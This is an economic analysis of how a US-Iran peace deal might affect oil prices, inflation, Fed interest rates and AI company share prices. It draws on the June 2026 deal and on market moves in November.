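Oil could react within hours. In early March, crude fell from about $120 a barrel to below $90 within days after President Trump said the war could end "very soon", according to *Are Markets Pricing in the End of the Iran War Too Soon?* (2026). There was no agreement yet, and the fighting had not stopped. Brent had a similar fall around the midterm elections, dropping 16% in three trading days, from about $113 to $94.62.

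These falls are the best evidence that fear can add a lot to the oil price and disappear quickly. But much of the fear had already gone by 4 December, when Brent closed at $91.63. After an earlier ceasefire, The Economist's *Ceasefire will not bring peace to world energy markets* reported that futures prices implied an oil price of about $75 at the end of 2026. The magazine expected some risk premium to remain because fighting could start again. If peace brought Brent down to $75, it would fall by about $17, less than it did around the elections.

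Supplies take longer to recover than prices. When the June deal raised hopes that the Strait of Hormuz would reopen, energy experts said shipping and insurance companies would first want to be confident that the agreement would hold (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Deal on ending the Iran war sends stocks soaring*). Oil producers also have to restart equipment and get tankers back to the right ports. At the time of the earlier ceasefire, The Economist estimated that Gulf output was down by 10 million barrels a day.

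This objection had weakened by December, because the Gulf was already loading more than 80% of its pre-war volume. Oil traders also act on the supply they expect, so prices can fall before the extra oil arrives.

Countries would still need to refill their oil stocks, which had fallen by nearly 1 billion barrels by early November. Doing that over two years would add about 1.4 million barrels a day to demand:

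1,000 million barrels ÷ 730 days ≈ 1.4 million barrels a day

The International Energy Agency expects a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, so refilling at that pace would leave most of the surplus. Peace could therefore keep oil cheap, but it might not immediately return prices to their 2025 average of $70.

### How much cheaper oil would lower inflation and interest rates

A fall of $17 a barrel would take about 40 cents off a gallon of petrol, which is 10% of its price in mid-November. Petrol makes up about 3% of the Consumer Price Index, so the direct effect on prices would be:

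0.03 × 10% = 0.3 percentage points

Yearly inflation would fall from about 4% to 3.7%, mostly within a month or two. Cheaper diesel and jet fuel would later hold down delivery charges and air fares. But if the price of petrol holds steady, most of its contribution to yearly inflation will disappear from March 2027 anyway, so peace would partly just make inflation fall sooner.

The Fed would find it hard to justify ending its rate increases over a change that small. Peace would not lower tariffs or the price of computer chips, which had helped keep core inflation high, and most Fed officials already worried that inflation could persist even with cheaper petrol. A deal in the days before the December meeting would almost certainly come too late to prevent an increase on 9 December.

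Peace could still affect the Fed's decisions in 2027. It would reduce the risk that the energy shock spreads to other prices, which was Warsh's reason for raising rates in September. Cheaper petrol also tends to lower the inflation people expect.

The June deal shows how traders weighed these arguments at the time. Before it, they saw a 71% chance that the Fed would raise rates in 2026, and afterwards a 57% chance, according to the Associated Press (2026). If they were thinking of a single quarter-point increase, the rate they expected fell by only 3.5 basis points:

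(0.71 − 0.57) × 25 = 3.5

The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.48% to 4.47%. Hunter (2026), in *Market snapshot*, thought the deal had pushed a Fed rate increase "into the long grass", but the Fed raised rates three months later.

Oil doesn't explain much of the later rise in yields either. Brent was only about 10% more expensive on 4 December than on 15 June, but the ten-year yield had risen by more than half a percentage point, to 5.02%. Strong growth, AI investment and inflation outside energy are more likely reasons. If so, yields would stay above their June level even if oil fell back to its June price.

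### How much lower rates would add to AI shares

In mid-November investors expected the Fed to raise rates by nearly 80 basis points by September 2027. In the most hopeful case, peace would persuade them that the December increase would be the last, which would remove about 55 basis points. If shares gain as much from lower expected rates as studies of Fed surprises suggest they lose from higher ones, about 5% to 9% per percentage point, they would rise by:

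0.55 × 5% ≈ 2.8%

0.55 × 9% ≈ 5.0%

The Nasdaq Composite needed to rise about 14% from its 4 December close to regain its October record, so lower expected rates would provide at most about a third of the recovery. Even if AI shares reacted twice as strongly as the whole market, they would gain at most about 10%, and only if the Fed did not raise rates again after December.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave would benefit less than their heavy borrowing suggests, because lenders were charging them mainly for the risk of default.

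Peace could also lower the risk premium on AI shares by calming fears of a wider war. That would raise their prices immediately, before inflation fell or the Fed cut rates.

### What happened after the June deal

The United States and Iran announced a tentative deal over the weekend of 13 and 14 June to extend a ceasefire and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. They left issues such as Iran's nuclear programme for another 60 days of talks. On Monday 15 June, Brent fell 4.8% to $83.17. The S&P 500 rose 1.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 3.1%, according to ABC News' *Stocks leap worldwide, and oil prices drop* (2026).

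AI shares were among those that rose the most. The memory-chip maker Micron gained 10.8%, Advanced Micro Devices 7% and Nvidia 3.5%. United Airlines, which benefits directly from cheaper fuel, rose 3.9%. At first sight, these gains fit the idea that a quick end to the war could rescue AI stocks.

Interest rates can't account for the gains, because long-term yields hardly moved. For the fast-growing company in the earlier pricing example, a 3.1% rise in the share price requires the discount rate to fall by about 0.09 percentage points, nine times as much as the ten-year yield fell that day:

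1 ÷ (0.0891 − 0.06) ≈ $34.4, compared with $33.3 before

The rest had to come from a lower risk premium or higher expected profits. Relief about the war is a natural explanation for a lower premium, since the deal was the day's main news and markets rose around the world.

But AI shares also had other reasons to rebound. The Nasdaq had fallen 4.2% on 5 June, after a month in which Labia compared markets to a casino around closing time. ABC News noted that AI shares sometimes reversed direction by the hour. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, rose 19.6% on its second day of trading, probably more because of excitement about its debut than events in the Gulf. So the deal alone did less for AI shares than the 3.1% rise suggests.

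The optimism lasted a few more days. On Thursday 18 June the Nasdaq 100 gained another 2.48%, led by Advanced Micro Devices, Intel and Nvidia (Prior, 2026, *US-Iran Peace Deal Sends Markets Surging, AMD, INTC and NVDA Lead Gains*).

On 23 June the Nasdaq fell 2.2% and the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks large chipmakers, lost nearly 8%, although oil was still cheaper than before the deal. Investors had begun to doubt whether technology companies would keep spending so much on AI. Later that week, shares fell again after Apple raised prices because of chip shortages and a report said OpenAI might delay its stock market listing until 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Expectations that the Fed would soon raise rates also hurt shares.

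The S&P 500 closed at 7,431 on the last trading day before the deal and at 7,554 on 15 June, the day after the announcement. By Friday 26 June it was at about 7,370, judging by Fortune's comparison with a year-end forecast. In less than two weeks it had lost the whole 15 June gain and fallen slightly below its close before the deal.

The deal broke down only after the June rally had failed. Brent was back above $100 on 23 July, and six days later Trump threatened to hit Iran hard. That timing makes it hard to blame the war for the rally's failure.

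June is an imperfect guide to what a deal in December would do. AI shares were near their records in June and had further to fall, and rates were lower, so investors had less to gain from a change in Fed policy. Lower share prices and higher yields would leave more room for a recovery after a December deal. But the good news about oil in June did not protect chipmakers from bad news about their customers.

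### AI shares and peace hopes in November

Oil fell several times in November on hopes of diplomacy or relief that the war wasn't getting worse. AI shares did not consistently benefit.

| Date | News about the war | Brent | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Tentative deal | −4.8% | Nasdaq Composite +3.1%, Nvidia +3.5% |
| 2 November | Iranian officials spoke of room for dialogue | −7.6% | Nasdaq 100 fell into a correction |
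| 4 November | No escalation after the midterms | −8.7% | S&P 500 +1.6%, Nvidia −3% |
| 24 November | Signs of US-Iran diplomacy | Fell | AI shares fell |

The most revealing of these days was 4 November, when the Dow rose 3% and oil fell almost twice as far, in percentage terms, as it had after the June deal. Relief about the war evidently lifted stocks, but mostly those of companies outside AI.

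AI shares might have fallen further on some of these days without the good news about oil. On 24 November, for example, they were also losing part of the previous day's gain, which followed Huang's return to Nvidia.

### What peace would leave unchanged

The political opposition to data centres has nothing to do with Iran, so states could still delay projects even if the war ended quickly. Peace might reduce the financial damage, because a delayed project costs its owner less when borrowing is cheaper, but it would not shorten the delay.

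Doubts about AI profits would also remain. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) warned on 7 November that the damage would probably be worse the longer the investment surge and its "associated financial engineering" continued. If that is right, a peace rally that encouraged companies to borrow more for data centres could make a later crash more severe.

Martin's 21 November column describes another weakness. Chipmaking countries such as South Korea and Taiwan earn money from the American companies that build data centres, and Mallika Sachdeva of Deutsche Bank said they were putting those earnings into US shares. Higher share prices help pay for more data centres, which need more chips. Sachdeva warned that this circular flow could become unstable if investors lowered their estimates of demand for AI. Chipmakers would then get fewer orders, and there would be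 fewer buyers for US shares.

The flow is small compared with the market it supports. South Korea's trade surplus in chips was close to $250 billion, and US shares had been worth about $73 trillion before the crash. Even if the whole surplus went into US shares, it would buy only about 0.3% of them:

$250 billion ÷ $73,000 billion ≈ 0.3%

New money can move prices by more than its share of the market, and Taiwan adds to the total. But if this flow reversed, it would probably worsen a fall in prices rather than start one. Peace would have little effect on the flow.

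According to Martin, Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius said that companies will eventually finish building the data centres they need, and that investment will then stop growing and may start to fall. Hatzius was optimistic about AI's economic benefits and did not expect this to happen in 2027. But investors who worry about it have a reason to pay less for Nvidia shares today, even if the war ends.

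The war may also leave lasting damage. The Greek financial site Bankingnews argued in *Why the day after the war in Iran brings an economic earthquake* (2026) that the world economy would not simply return to its pre-war state even if the war ended the next day. In its headline, the site also predicted an AI crash and a flight of capital. The first claim is easier to accept because oil stocks are empty and core inflation has risen.

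### Why a deal could still produce a strong rally

Shares did well during much of the war, which might suggest that peace would do little to lift them. The Irish Times' *Six months into the Iran war, stock markets are still well ahead* (2026) concluded in September that the old advice to buy when the cannons sound had held up again. Reuters' *Iran war and AI boom drive wild ride on global markets* (2026) described the first half of the year as a clash between the war and a seemingly unstoppable AI boom.

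However, some of the wartime gains were bets on peace, so the records set during the war don't prove that investors were indifferent to it. In early May, before the June deal, Edwards (2026) reported in *Wall Street has decided the war is already over* that shares were rising around the world on progress in talks. US shares had also gained nearly 3% after the United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire in April, according to UnHerd (2026), although oil still cost over 50% more than at the start of the war.

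Other forces outweighed the war's effect on US shares over the year as a whole, as an early forecast shows. Continuum Economics' *Markets* forecast that a war of four to eight weeks would cause a 10% correction in US shares and that energy prices would take three or four quarters to return to normal. It also forecast that Fed rate cuts would help lift the S&P 500 to 7,200 by the end of 2026, with the ten-year yield down to 4%. Instead, the war went on for more than nine months, the Fed raised rates and the yield was about 5% in early December. The S&P 500 was still at 7,297, slightly above the forecast for a short war.

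The case for a sharp rally now is mainly that a deal would be a surprise. In early November the consultancy Eurasia Group put the chance of a negotiated agreement at only 10%. If, for example, AI shares would be worth 6% more with a deal than without one, and investors saw a 10% chance of a deal, prices would already include 0.6 points of that gain and the announcement would add about 5.4%. If investors saw a 70% chance, it would add less than 2%. A deal that few people expected could therefore lift AI shares by more in a day than the one in June did.

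Investors would also remember that the June deal failed. The investment bank Jefferies had warned during an earlier ceasefire rally that the truce might be unstable and that AI shares were expensive, according to Free Press Journal's *Global Markets Rally On US–Iran Ceasefire, But Jefferies Flags Fragile Outlook*. Some investors would probably wait for tankers to pass safely through the strait for several weeks before taking a second deal seriously. By then, Nvidia's next results or a new state limit on data centres could matter more to AI shares than the oil price.
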